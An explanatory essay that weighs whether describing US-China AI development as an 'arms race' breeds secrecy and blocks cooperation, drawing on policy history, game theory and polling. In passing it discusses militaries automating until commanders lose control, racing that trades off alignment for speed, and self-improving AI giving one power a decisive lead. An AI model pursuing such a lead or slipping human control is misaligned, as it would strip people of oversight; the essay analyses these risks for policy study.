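# Does calling AI development an arms race cause needless secrecy and hinder international cooperation?

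## What is the argument, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

In an arms race, rival states rapidly build up military power in response to each other. Britain and Germany raced to build battleships before the First World War, and the United States and the Soviet Union raced to build nuclear weapons during the Cold War. Since about 2017, politicians, company executives and journalists have applied the phrase to artificial intelligence (AI), mostly with the United States and China in mind. Some ethicists and arms-control scholars have objected that the phrase does harm, because people who believe they are in a race will hide their work from the other side and turn down chances to cooperate with it.

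The objection is to *race framing*, which means describing AI development as a contest between countries that one of them will win. An *actual race* is competitive behaviour by states or companies, whatever anyone calls it. Either can exist without the other, since two governments can compete hard while talking of partnership, and a minister can announce a race against a country that isn't competing. The framing also mixes two comparisons, the arms race and the space race, and whether either fits AI is a separate question. An arms race has no finish line, whereas the space race ended with the Moon landing. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan uses the space race comparison ("Just like we won the space race"), in a passage that contributors to Lawfare, a website on law and national security, single out for criticism.

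Two states can slide into an arms race that neither wanted. Scholars of international relations explain this by the *security dilemma*, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so the other responds in kind. Suppose state A fears cyberattacks and trains an AI model to find weaknesses in its own power grid. The same model would find weaknesses in state B's grid. Officials in B cannot see what A intends, so they build their own model and classify the work to hide what it can do from A. Officials in A now see a secret programme and conclude that they were right to worry. All of this can happen without anyone calling it a race. If the word matters, it matters because it affects how B's officials guess at A's intentions. When A's president has promised to win a race, it is easier for them to assume that A is hostile.

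### How the framing spread

A Google search for "AI arms race" returned fewer than 300 results before 2016 and more than 50,000 by 2018, according to a count by Zwetsloot, Toner and Ding that McInerney repeats in *Yellow Techno-Peril*. The most important year in between was 2017. In July, China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles took notice at once. In September, the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would become "ruler of the world". Also that year, Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, told US intelligence officials that China had launched a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all mental work. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch for government money. Transformer's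 *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* retells that episode in a history of the idea. It draws on research its author did with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a leading critic of the framing, so the history supports an argument, though its main events are on the public record.

The language reached official reports in 2021. The National Security Commission on AI, a US body chaired by the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, wrote that the country "must win the AI competition". It called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*).

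On July 23, 2025, the Trump administration released "Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan", which listed more than 90 federal actions, according to the Stimson Center's *Beyond the Space Race*. The plan's first line described the United States as being in a race for "global dominance" in AI. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing the same year, said that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and to spare developers European-style rules. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) treats his remark as typical of how politicians use the race to argue for light regulation. In 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the "real threat to AI safety" was any other nation setting the global standard, and that September President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

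### The case against the framing

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) gave the objection the form that later critics have built on. The two Cambridge researchers wrote it in November 2017, four months after Beijing published its plan, and it shared the best-paper award at a conference on AI and ethics the following year. They acknowledged that talk of a race had some basis, since research groups in industry were competing for a small pool of talent and governments had changed strategy. They wanted to separate the dangers of the race narrative from those of an actual race and those of somebody winning.

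The narrative can do harm even if no government is seriously racing. A leader who talks of victory casts everyone else working on the technology as an opponent, which makes a safety review or a shared standard look like lost time. The talk can also bring about the race it describes, since a government that hears its rival promise to win has a reason to speed up. Some later critics make this their main point. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* summarises a set of essays from Cambridge, published in June 2026, whose contributors argue that the framing is powerful less because it is accurate than because it can fulfil itself. Rendall and colleagues make a similar argument about policy. They say China does not yet appear set on racing to superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans at mental work), so the United States should avoid provoking it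 into doing so.

An actual race is dangerous whoever wins. When one team seems close to a breakthrough, the others have an incentive to skip tests and release a system before it is ready, which Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh describe as corner-cutting on safety and governance. They also warn of conflict, and Rendall and colleagues note that states have gone to war because they feared a rival was about to gain a decisive lead. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over an AI programme that looks harmless, but think both might take that risk if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

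Another worry is that winning the race could give one group a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead so large that it could impose its will on every rival. Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to this worry in slides published by the Future of Life Institute (2019), where he asked whether a race to AGI would have room for many winners and whether anyone could achieve "unassailable leadership". Such a lead would concentrate power in one group even if that group had been slow and careful while gaining it.

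It matters whether a harm comes from the race narrative or from the race itself, because the remedies differ. People can reduce the harm from the narrative by talking about AI development differently, and Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh sketch some other framings. Different language would do little to stop a laboratory from skipping tests because a competitor is a month behind.

Their abstract lists corner-cutting and conflict as harms, but not secrecy. Secrecy comes up indirectly in Ó hÉigeartaigh's 2019 slides, which list "expertise-sharing and cooperation" among the concerns about a race to AGI, and models of sharing and openness among the things to work on now. So the claim that race talk causes secrecy extends the original argument and needs its own evidence.

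In *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, Hagendorff (2019) compared 21 sets of ethical guidelines from governments, companies and researchers. Seventeen covered privacy and seventeen covered accountability, but only about a third covered military uses, dual-use technology or an AI arms race. He argued that constant comparison between China, the United States and Europe makes the fear of inferiority a motive for research. In its cruder military form, the fear is that the other side will overrun us if we don't keep pace. Under that pressure, he argued, developers see ethical considerations as impediments and drop them. They also come to see competitors as enemies, or at least threats, and Hagendorff cited psychological research on how badly people treat those they regard as outsiders.

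Much of this is plausible, but Hagendorff blurred the distinction that Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh had drawn between the race narrative and an actual race. He wrote that the AI race makes precautions, cooperation and dialogue less likely "whether a mere narrative or a harsh reality". If both do the same damage, finding that damage cannot show which of them caused it. He did not try to measure either one, and the research on outsiders concerns group psychology in general, not the conduct of ministries and laboratories.

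### Four claims in one

The charge that race framing causes needless secrecy and hinders cooperation bundles together at least four claims:

1. Race framing changes what people believe, for instance about China's intentions or about how much a lead is worth.
2. Those beliefs make governments and companies more secretive.
3. The added secrecy is unnecessary.
4. Race framing makes countries cooperate less.

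The charge of needless secrecy holds only if claims 1 to 3 are all true. Someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all three together only about a one in three chance. The charge about cooperation does not depend on the charge about secrecy, since a government can publish everything its scientists do and still refuse to negotiate.

For the argument to hold, calling AI development an arms race must change the beliefs of officials, who have intelligence briefings and may take little from a slogan. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that Biden's senior aides brought up China in every background conversation and were blunter in private than in public about the need to stay ahead. This suggests that the aides really did believe in a contest with China, but it doesn't show where they got the belief.

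Believing in a race doesn't have to produce secrecy either. A government might advertise its progress to attract talent or discourage a rival. The Trump administration has wanted to spread American hardware, software and standards as widely as possible, and has described doing so as winning. Companies also guard trade secrets from one another for commercial reasons unrelated to geopolitics.

The argument also needs a standard for what counts as "unnecessary" secrecy. Some true information is dangerous to spread, a risk that specialists call an *information hazard*. A laboratory would be right to withhold a working recipe for a pathogen, for example, even if nobody had ever mentioned a race. Secrecy is unnecessary in the relevant sense only if its harms, such as keeping safety findings from other developers, outweigh the benefits of protecting the information.

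Critics describe two ways that calling AI development an arms race might reduce cooperation. McInerney argues that American coverage presents the United States and China as opposed civilisations, which makes it hard to imagine them working together. Her evidence is the language of that coverage, and she does not trace in detail how it affects politics in China. The second way is by encouraging fatalism. *Counter considerations on AI arms races* observes that advocates of racing commonly claim China would race whatever the United States did. Anyone who accepts this will see no point in trying diplomacy.

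Whether that fatalism is justified depends on what kind of game the two states are playing. In the table, state A chooses whether to hold back or race, and the numbers rank the outcomes for it from 4 (best) to 1 (worst).

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** A holds back | 3 | 1 |
| **Prisoner's dilemma:** A races | 4 | 2 |
| **Trust dilemma:** A holds back | 4 | 1 |
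| **Trust dilemma:** A races | 3 | 2 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, A does better by racing whatever B does. In the trust dilemma, the best outcome for A is mutual restraint, and A's choice depends on p, the probability that B will hold back. If we treat the ranks as payoffs, A can expect 4p + (1 − p) = 1 + 3p from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p from racing, so holding back is better whenever p is above one half. Belligerent speeches that lowered p from 0.6 to 0.4 would therefore lead A to race in the trust dilemma, but would not change its choice in the prisoner's dilemma.

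Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, identify the prisoner's dilemma as a central tenet of the case for racing, and reject it. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the situation is a trust dilemma. They reason that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing to build it also risks great-power war and loss of control of the technology, so a state that cares about survival should prefer that nobody race. If they are right, calling AI development an arms race could influence what states do, but it would be only one of the things that inform p, along with others such as chip orders and spy reports.

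Calling AI development an arms race might also mislead people about whether racing is in their interest. In the blog post *AI as a Trojan horse race*, on worldspiritsockpuppet, Katja Grace points out that many people building AI very fast doesn't make speed the best selfish choice. She argues that people who confuse the two use the supposed race to justify giving up on coordination.

### The rival explanation

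Rivalry may cause both race talk and secrecy, so that the two rise together without either causing the other. Two powers with opposed interests and a technology of military value would keep secrets and quarrel over rules whatever their competition was called, and their leaders would talk of winning because they wanted to win. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh concede part of this when they write that the rhetoric reflects real shifts in strategy.

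Recent American policy gives the rival explanation some support. Biden's officials took the race to mean keeping advanced chips out of Chinese hands. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) reports that Trump's officials kept the language but resumed sales of certain Nvidia chips to China. If the phrase drove policy, it would be odd for the policy to change direction while the phrase stayed the same. A weaker version of the critics' claim could still hold, that the phrase leaves officials free to choose how to compete but makes negotiated limits harder to propose.

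Experiments offer the cleanest way to tell the explanations apart. Researchers can give people identical facts, using race language for a randomly chosen group and neutral language for the rest, so any systematic difference must come from the wording. But survey respondents may not respond as governments would. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studies racing itself and, in an exploratory analysis, links players' unsafe choices to their position in a stylised race. Every player faced a rival and had a reason to outpace it, and the treatments varied only the maximum private risk, so the study bears on actual races but did not test the effect of calling something a race.

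Outside the laboratory, researchers could test the argument by looking at when secrecy increases. If arms-race language causes secrecy, secrecy should grow after the language hardens, even when budgets, chip controls and military tension hold steady. If rivalry itself is the cause, secrecy should follow those conditions and change little in response to speeches. Researchers could also compare how much companies hide from different competitors. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a critic who maintains that the real race to AGI is between companies based mostly in the United States. If those companies hide their methods from each other as carefully as from China, commercial competition explains their secrecy better than talk of a national contest does.

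Testimony from people affected by the race language is hard to interpret. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the American plan came out in July 2025. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant there said that the plan, with its first line about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. The participant singled out the wording, which supports the critics' argument. But this is one remark, and the plan also contained more than 90 federal actions meant to secure American dominance. The wording itself did harm only if those people would have been in a stronger position had the plan set out the same actions under a milder first line.

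## Is AI development in fact an arms race?

Doug Burgum, the US interior secretary, has said that the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* opens with a recording of the remark. If Burgum is right, critics of the phrase are objecting to an accurate description. An accurate description can still do harm, but it is harder to ask officials to stop using it.

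Analysts disagree about whether AI development is an arms race. In *Promethean Rivalry*, Drexel likens the rivalry to both the nuclear arms race and the space race. Diehl and Lambach (2022), in *(K)ein „AI Arms Race“?*, see a clear competition over AI but not a classic arms race. Analysts disagree partly because the phrase covers three contests. Armed forces are putting AI into weapons and command systems, companies and governments are competing to spread AI through their economies, and a few laboratories are trying to build superintelligence. The term could fit one of these contests but not the other two.

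### Military AI

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Paul Scharre (2021) of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, tested the label against a definition from Michael Wallace's 1979 work on arms races and escalation. Under that definition, two or more countries are in an arms race when they raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time because they are competing with each other, not for domestic reasons. The countries must also have roughly comparable capabilities, and each must shape its foreign and defence policy largely around the other's. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10 per cent and can reach 20 or 25.

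Scharre accepted that the United States and China arguably meet the conditions about capabilities and policy, but he thought their spending did not fit the label. Bloomberg Government had identified about $5 billion of AI research and development in the US defence budget for 2020, roughly 0.7 per cent of a total above $700 billion. In a later interview with Rodriguez, he put AI's share at about 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition", in which the advantage goes to armed forces whose culture can absorb the technology.

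Hardly any new technology could pass this test, even if two armed forces were matching each other's programmes one for one. Raising the growth of a $700 billion budget from 5 to 10 per cent takes an extra $35 billion in one year. For AI to do this alone, spending on it would have had to jump from $5 billion to about $40 billion. Scharre noted that other scholars set different thresholds or none, but that their definitions tend to include a rapid rise in either spending or forces.

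The Pentagon's request for AI funding, a narrower measure, rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to Transformer. That is growth of about 31 per cent a year, which is above Wallace's range. But it started from a small base, and the figures evidently leave out much of what Bloomberg counted and cover only one of the two countries.

The evidence on China is thinner. In its 2017 AI plan, China promised to "promote all kinds of AI technology to become quickly embedded" in defence innovation. *The Future of Destruction*, from HDIAC, a US Defense Department information centre, quotes that line and finds "all of the hallmarks of a new arms race". Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, but his company was selling AI to the Pentagon. A statement of intent and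 a contractor's estimate do not establish that both countries are building up abnormally fast.

Money may also be a poor measure of this kind of competition. Before the First World War, the British and German navies could count each other's battleships, but nobody can count AI systems that way, as both Scharre and Rendall et al. point out, so two governments could each overestimate the other and build in response to forces that do not exist. Scharre also argued that counting private investment would weaken the case for calling it an *arms* race, since most of that money does not go into weapons. That argument now looks weaker, because Chatham House (2026) reports that defence and dual-use technology is booming and that the line between civil and military work is blurring. If armed forces can buy a capable model from a civilian company, the defence budget will understate what they have.

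Although Scharre saw no arms race, he thought military AI could still be dangerous. He described the situation as a security dilemma and worried about two ways it could leave everyone worse off. One was that each side might automate more of its operations just to keep up with the other's speed, until commanders could no longer control or stop the fighting. Robert Work, then US deputy defence secretary, asked in 2016 what the United States would do if its competitors let machines make decisions faster than humans could, "even if they're bad". Scharre compared the danger to automated trading, where fast algorithms have contributed to sudden crashes. Regulators have responded to those crashes by halting the market, but war has no regulator who could do the same.

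Scharre did accept the phrase for this danger, in its biological sense, in which predators and prey evolve against each other and each may end up no better off relative to the other. The nearest current example involves Russia and Ukraine, not China or the United States. Arbel and Tokson (2026), two law professors, report in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay on the Lawfare website, that Russia and Ukraine both deploy drones that can identify and destroy targets without explicit human permission.

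The other danger is that armed forces will cut corners on safety. Scharre's main example is the V-22 Osprey, a US aircraft with tilting rotors, which crashed four times during development, killing 30 service members. Under pressure to keep to schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic hazard known as vortex ring state, which later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The case shows that armed forces skip tests when they are in a hurry, but not that foreign competition makes them hurry, because the V-22's manager blamed a funding deadline.

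More direct evidence came later, when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered AI into a range of military systems. He said that military AI was going to be a race and that "speed wins". He added that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that an AI system's behaviour departs from what people intend. Scharre had warned about accepting such risks for speed, and Hegseth gave the race as his reason for doing so. His remarks are not evidence of how many tests anyone has skipped.

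So in late 2026, "arms race" partly fits military AI. Both sides are under pressure to keep up, and at least one has announced that it will accept more risk to do so. But there is no good public evidence of the matched, abnormal build-up that Wallace had in mind.

### Spreading AI through the economy

The label fits civilian AI much less well than military AI. Heather Roff argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2019 that the arms race framing "misrepresents the competition going on among countries" (quoted in Scharre). In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, his introduction to the same issue, Mecklin (2019) called the comparison with the nuclear arms race misleading because AI is many technologies and most of its applications are probably not military. Scharre similarly wrote that AI is more like electricity than a missile.

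The stakes can still be high. Scharre noted that China's share of the world's manufacturing output fell from roughly a third in 1790 to 6 per cent in 1900, when Europe had 62 per cent. By 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 per cent of the world's land. Countries that were slow to adopt industrial technology lost more than most countries lose in an arms race. But they lost it over a century, and the remedy would have been to industrialise, not to build more guns than their neighbours.

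Justin Sherman, then a fellow at New America, objected to the idea that one country's gain must be the other's loss. In his essay *Reframing the U.S.-China AI "Arms Race"*, which HSToday's *China-U.S. Competition on A.I* summarises, he argued that this view ignores how much the American and Chinese AI sectors depend on each other. In *Don't Call It an 'Arms Race'*, Sherman (2019) supported targeted sanctions against Chinese entities that gained an unfair advantage, but opposed stopping all collaboration.

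Sherman was writing before the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, and relations have become far more hostile since. But the two countries' AI sectors remain entangled, which makes them very different from sealed national weapons programmes. Arbel and Tokson point out that the Chinese company DeepSeek built smaller versions of its R1 model on Llama, a model from the American company Meta, and that Meta reportedly set up teams to work out how DeepSeek had succeeded. They also cite Anthropic's finding that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its models, so that they could train their own models on the answers. This use of fraudulent accounts is closer to theft than to the mutual benefit Sherman had in mind.

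*Das gefährliche Bild des „KI-Wettrüstens“* ("The dangerous image of the 'AI arms race'"; Schmid, Diehl and Reuter, 2025) offers the fullest alternative to the idea of an arms race. It summarises a study of 34 strategy papers from China, the United States and the European Union, which the three researchers carried out with Daniel Lambach. They start from an objection they credit to Asaro's *What is an 'Artificial Intelligence Arms Race' Anyway?* (2019), that calling AI development an arms race assumes states care only about security and live in a purely competitive world.

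Schmid and her co-authors found that governments' AI strategy papers only partly fit each element of an arms race. In an arms race, one side's gain is the other's loss, states act as single units and put security first, and AI is a weapon. The governments wavered between zero-sum thinking and the prospect of shared gains. They presented themselves as steering networks of companies, ministries and universities, and they sought economic growth and national status as well as security. Officials occasionally mentioned weapons, as in a Chinese document that refers to "killer bees", but more often described AI as a key technology for the whole economy.

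The researchers therefore propose the term *geopolitical innovation race*, meaning a contest for technological supremacy between networks of companies, states and research institutes that also cooperate. But *Arms Race or Innovation Race?* (2025), a notice from PEASEC's laboratory in Darmstadt, describes the opportunities for cooperation across borders as "rarely used". The strategy papers the researchers quote also date from 2017 to 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and governments write such papers partly for show. The researchers note that the American state and American industry have grown closer since 2025. Their term describes the economic contest well, but it keeps the word "race", and they concede that talk of any kind of race helps make innovation a geopolitical matter.

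Chinese policy fits this account better than American speeches do. China's AI+ Initiative, which Transformer describes as the country's most comprehensive AI blueprint, aims to put AI to use across industries, mainly to boost the economy and cope with demographic problems. The country's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a general-purpose technology to "turbocharge" a wide range of sectors. Ruby Scanlon, a researcher quoted by CNAS (2026), said the Chinese government "was really pushing this diffusion agenda", meaning the spread of the technology into ordinary use.

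AI development is still a competition, and China is ahead in parts of it. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* says that China leads the world in installing industrial robots and is pioneering factories that run around the clock without human workers. The United States leads on other measures. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* reviews several such measures and cautions that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

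Leading the AI market may not bring lasting dominance either. Arbel and Tokson argue that AI products have few *network effects*, the advantage a telephone network or social media site gains because each new user makes it more valuable to the others. Customers can switch to another model when it is cheaper or better. They grant that there are strong arguments on both sides about whether some company will find a way to keep its customers.

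Of the three contests, the contest to adopt AI fits the term "arms race" least. In an arms race, each side's new weapons make the other less safe. A Chinese hospital that uses AI to read scans does not make Americans less safe, and an American hospital can do the same soon after.

### Superintelligence

Many of the people in Washington who worry most about losing think that whoever first builds AGI, or the superintelligence that might follow it, will gain a decisive strategic advantage. Transformer traces how this belief became popular in US policy circles under President Biden, along with the beliefs that AGI was imminent and would arrive suddenly. If all three beliefs are true, the contest might resemble the race for the atomic bomb.

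A critic quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* remarks that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win. In "The Most Dangerous Fiction", a 2026 book chapter, Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that China is not racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. In a line Rendall and colleagues quote, he calls the story that it is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Whether he is right about China depends on what Chinese officials and companies are doing, not on who promotes the story or why.

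Chinese officials left AGI and superintelligence out of the AI+ Initiative. In the 15th Five-Year Plan, released in March 2026, they committed to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". Transformer reads this as cautious wording from a government that has not settled on an approach. The Chinese term, which translates more directly as "general-purpose artificial intelligence", is also less dramatic than the English one because it suggests wide application more than a threshold that someone crosses first.

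Officials have not done much to suggest a hidden purpose either. A state that wanted to build AGI would probably need to bring the country's advanced chips under central control, and Transformer reports no concerted move to do so. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China in 2025 that they found no sign of large investment in anything like a Manhattan Project. They wrote that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted AGI was close and saw current methods as a promising but probably inadequate step towards it.

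Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote the chapter, co-wrote the article in The Wire China, and worked on the research behind the Transformer history, so these should not count as three independent findings. Chan's testimony is separate, and he reached a similar conclusion. A deeper problem is that all of this evidence is public, and a secret project might not show up in it. The Manhattan Project did not appear in any published plan. Rendall and colleagues allow for this, writing that China is not obviously behaving like a competitor in such a race "at any rate in public". They also cite an October 2025 NBC News report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

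The chief executives of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have been more open, all saying that they want to build AGI. But Transformer notes that Zhipu raised about $2 billion from all its funding rounds and its stock market listing, whereas Microsoft alone put $13 billion into OpenAI. American companies are spending hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Chan says Chinese developers are racing along "other axes of progress", such as efficiency and adoption.

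The comparison between Zhipu and OpenAI somewhat exaggerates the gap, because Zhipu is a start-up, while Alibaba is a very large company that can fund research from its own revenue. State money is also available. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reports that the state-owned Bank of China announced 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) of investment in the AI industry, though not specifically in AGI.

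It is also unclear whether Chinese companies spend less by choice. Chan attributes their priorities partly to "industry constraints", and Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, says that betting everything on computing power would make no sense for laboratories with fewer advanced chips and less capital. Under American export controls, a company that cannot buy enough chips to compete at the frontier will look much like one that does not want to compete. The spending figures are therefore good evidence that China is behind in computing power, but weaker evidence of what its companies would do if they could catch up. American sales of better chips to China may eventually help to settle this by showing whether the companies spend more when they can buy more.

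Those sales are also evidence against the label, because the United States did not sell the Soviet Union parts for its bombs during the Cold War. Rendall and colleagues take the sales as a sign that the US government has not consistently behaved as if it were racing.

Arbel and Tokson criticize the idea of a race to superintelligence for a different reason. They argue that military competition over AI has no finish line, since each side will accumulate capabilities indefinitely. For a lasting win, a country would have to use a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission. Arbel and Tokson write that if officials mean this by "winning", they should tell the public.

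The lack of a finish line is a good objection to comparing AI development with the space race, but a weaker objection to comparing it with an arms race, which has no finish line either. Most people use "arms race" to mean something close to a contest that nobody can win but in which neither side dares to stop.

Their stronger argument is that knowledge spreads to competitors. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024 and disclosed little about how it worked. The release itself showed competitors that the approach could succeed, so OpenAI's speed helped them catch up. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. JPMorganChase similarly expects China to develop comparable technology, after which the competition will shift again. Some leads do last, and Arbel and Tokson give stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips as examples. Those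 depend on factories and on skills that engineers cannot easily write down, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers and when companies hire each other's researchers.

The main exception they allow is AI that improves itself. Suppose, to simplify, that capability is a single number that doubles every *T* months once an AI system starts improving itself, and that the rival's system starts *d* months later. The leader will then be ahead by a factor of 2^(*d*/*T*) for as long as the doubling continues, so a small lead becomes a large one only if progress is very fast. With a gap of four months and a doubling time of a year, the leader is about 26 per cent ahead, which a determined rival could probably tolerate. If capability doubles every month, the same gap puts the leader ahead by a factor of 16.

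Arbel and Tokson doubt that a country could gain a lasting lead by using AI to speed up AI development. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to let the second country catch up. Rendall and colleagues take the possibility more seriously, and think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work that AI coding agents do for AI companies. Even a sixteenfold lead might not be decisive between nuclear powers. Rendall and colleagues cite James Fearon, a political scientist who wrote for a RAND Corporation collection on the subject, as arguing that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence. *Against racing to AGI* also disputes that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage. Nobody can test these arguments yet, and a government can act on the danger without being sure of it.

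In late 2026, companies, most of them American, are racing to build AGI, and the US government sometimes behaves as if China were in the race too. This is not an arms race between states, but it could become one faster than either of the other contests could, because China's leaders would only have to decide that the Americans are right about what superintelligence would do. Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the story of a US-China race to AGI a dangerous fiction partly for this reason.

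## Does calling it a race change what people and governments do?

Talk of a race could change what governments do by swaying opinion at home or alarming the rival. At home, it would work through a *framing effect*, in which people judge the same facts differently depending on how they are worded. Someone who keeps hearing "arms race" might favour bigger military budgets and lighter regulation than someone who hears "competition". Abroad, it would work as a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, because officials in Beijing would take American promises to win as a plan and speed up in response.

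### Experiments and polls

Zhang and Dafoe (2019) tested several messages about an arms race on 2,000 American adults for *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey report from the Center for the Governance of AI. The polling company YouGov interviewed the participants in 2018, before ChatGPT was released and before the United States restricted chip sales to China. Every participant read that "leading analysts" believed an "AI arms race" was beginning, in which the United States and China were spending billions of dollars on AI for surveillance, autonomous weapons, cyber operations and propaganda. Zhang and Dafoe then randomly divided the participants into four groups and gave three of the groups something more to read.

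| Group | Extra text | Change in support for military AI | Change in support for cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | None | – | – |
| Nationalism | A call to stay ahead of China, with a leaked memo about China's "21st Century Manhattan Project" | None detected | None detected |
| War risks | A warning of catastrophic accidents, with Elon Musk on AI competition as the likeliest cause of a third world war | Fell | None detected |
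| Common humanity | The same warning, with Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of the world | None detected | None detected |

Participants rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI so as not to fall behind China, even if that made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China to avoid the dangers, even if it had to give up some advantages. On average, people weakly agreed with both. The two ratings were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), so most people did not share the assumption, common among critics of the race framing, that arming and cooperating are opposites.

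The size of the one effect is uncertain. The chapter on the experiment, *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, gives the fall in agreement as 27 per cent, but the Center for the Governance of AI wrote in the executive summary that the message "slightly decreases" support. "Slightly" would fit a fall of 0.27 points on the agreement scale better than a fall of more than a quarter. The effect also looks fragile, because the war-risk and common-humanity messages shared the same paragraph of warnings and differed only in the quotation, yet only the version quoting Musk measurably changed people's opinions.

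The nationalist message comes closest to the language that critics object to, and it had no detectable effect. This is only weak evidence against the critics, because the control group had also read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore measured only the effect of adding a nationalist message to that claim. It was also fairly small, and with about 500 people in each group, Zhang and Dafoe could easily have missed a shift of five percentage points.

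More recent polls have found larger shifts when the pollster describes what a rival is doing. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults about AI-enabled weapons, and 39 per cent supported developing them. Support rose to 53 per cent if another country was building them, according to Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025). In a message test by America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling project, support for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent after participants considered the threat of China becoming the world leader.

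Neither poll isolates the effect of the word "race". Gallup changed the facts people were asked to suppose, so its result is about how people respond to an actual race. The security dilemma would predict that result. In the message test, people answered the same question before and after a warning, and some may have guessed how the pollster expected their answers to change.

Voters can accept that there is an AI race without wanting faster development, and they become less keen on winning when it conflicts with safety. Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports on a survey of 2,702 registered voters, most of whom preferred stricter AI rules even when told that these might cede the lead to China. In a 2025 survey by the same firm, most voters had also wanted to keep America's lead and slow China's progress. TIME reported a similar preference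 for safety in June 2024, when 50 per cent of voters wanted the United States to use its advantage in the AI race to enforce safety limits, and 23 per cent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible.

Some of these polls come from advocacy organisations. The AI Policy Institute, which commissioned the 2024 poll, advocates a more cautious path. In the institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent across eight questions. The questions differed in policy as well as wording, so the 19-point range does not reflect wording alone. None of the questions tested race language.

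In a RAND (2025) survey conducted in spring 2025, before the AI Action Plan came out, 72 per cent of respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership, but they were no more worried than others about Chinese leadership. RAND's researchers infer that this worry comes from broader views of China rather than fears about AI. If they are right, much of the public would dislike the idea of losing to China in AI even if nobody called it a race.

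Framing can still affect what people want governments to do about AI. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) told a randomly chosen group from a sample of 2,142 Americans about AI's environmental benefits, and the group became less supportive of regulation. But the study's messages differed in information, not just wording. None of these studies compared race language with neutral language while keeping the facts identical. Such an experiment would be cheap to run, and critics badly need one to test their argument.

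Even a large effect on the public would be weak evidence of an effect on policy. A time-series study of the American policy agenda, *Is Technology Governance Changing*, found signs that public discussion influenced policymakers only when it was about AI in general or AI's role in economic innovation. Officials also hear about China from advisers, lobbyists and intelligence agencies, who probably influence them more than polls do.

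### Race language in the press

Imbrie, Gelles and colleagues (2021) at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, counted how often the press presents AI as a competition. For *Contending Frames*, they searched more than seven million English-language articles from 2012 to 2020 and found 125,567 that mentioned AI. They recorded 1,702 uses of a competition frame, compared with 688 for a frame about the end of work, 670 for an economic gold rush and 480 for killer robots. In 2020, the competition frame appeared about as often as the other three combined.

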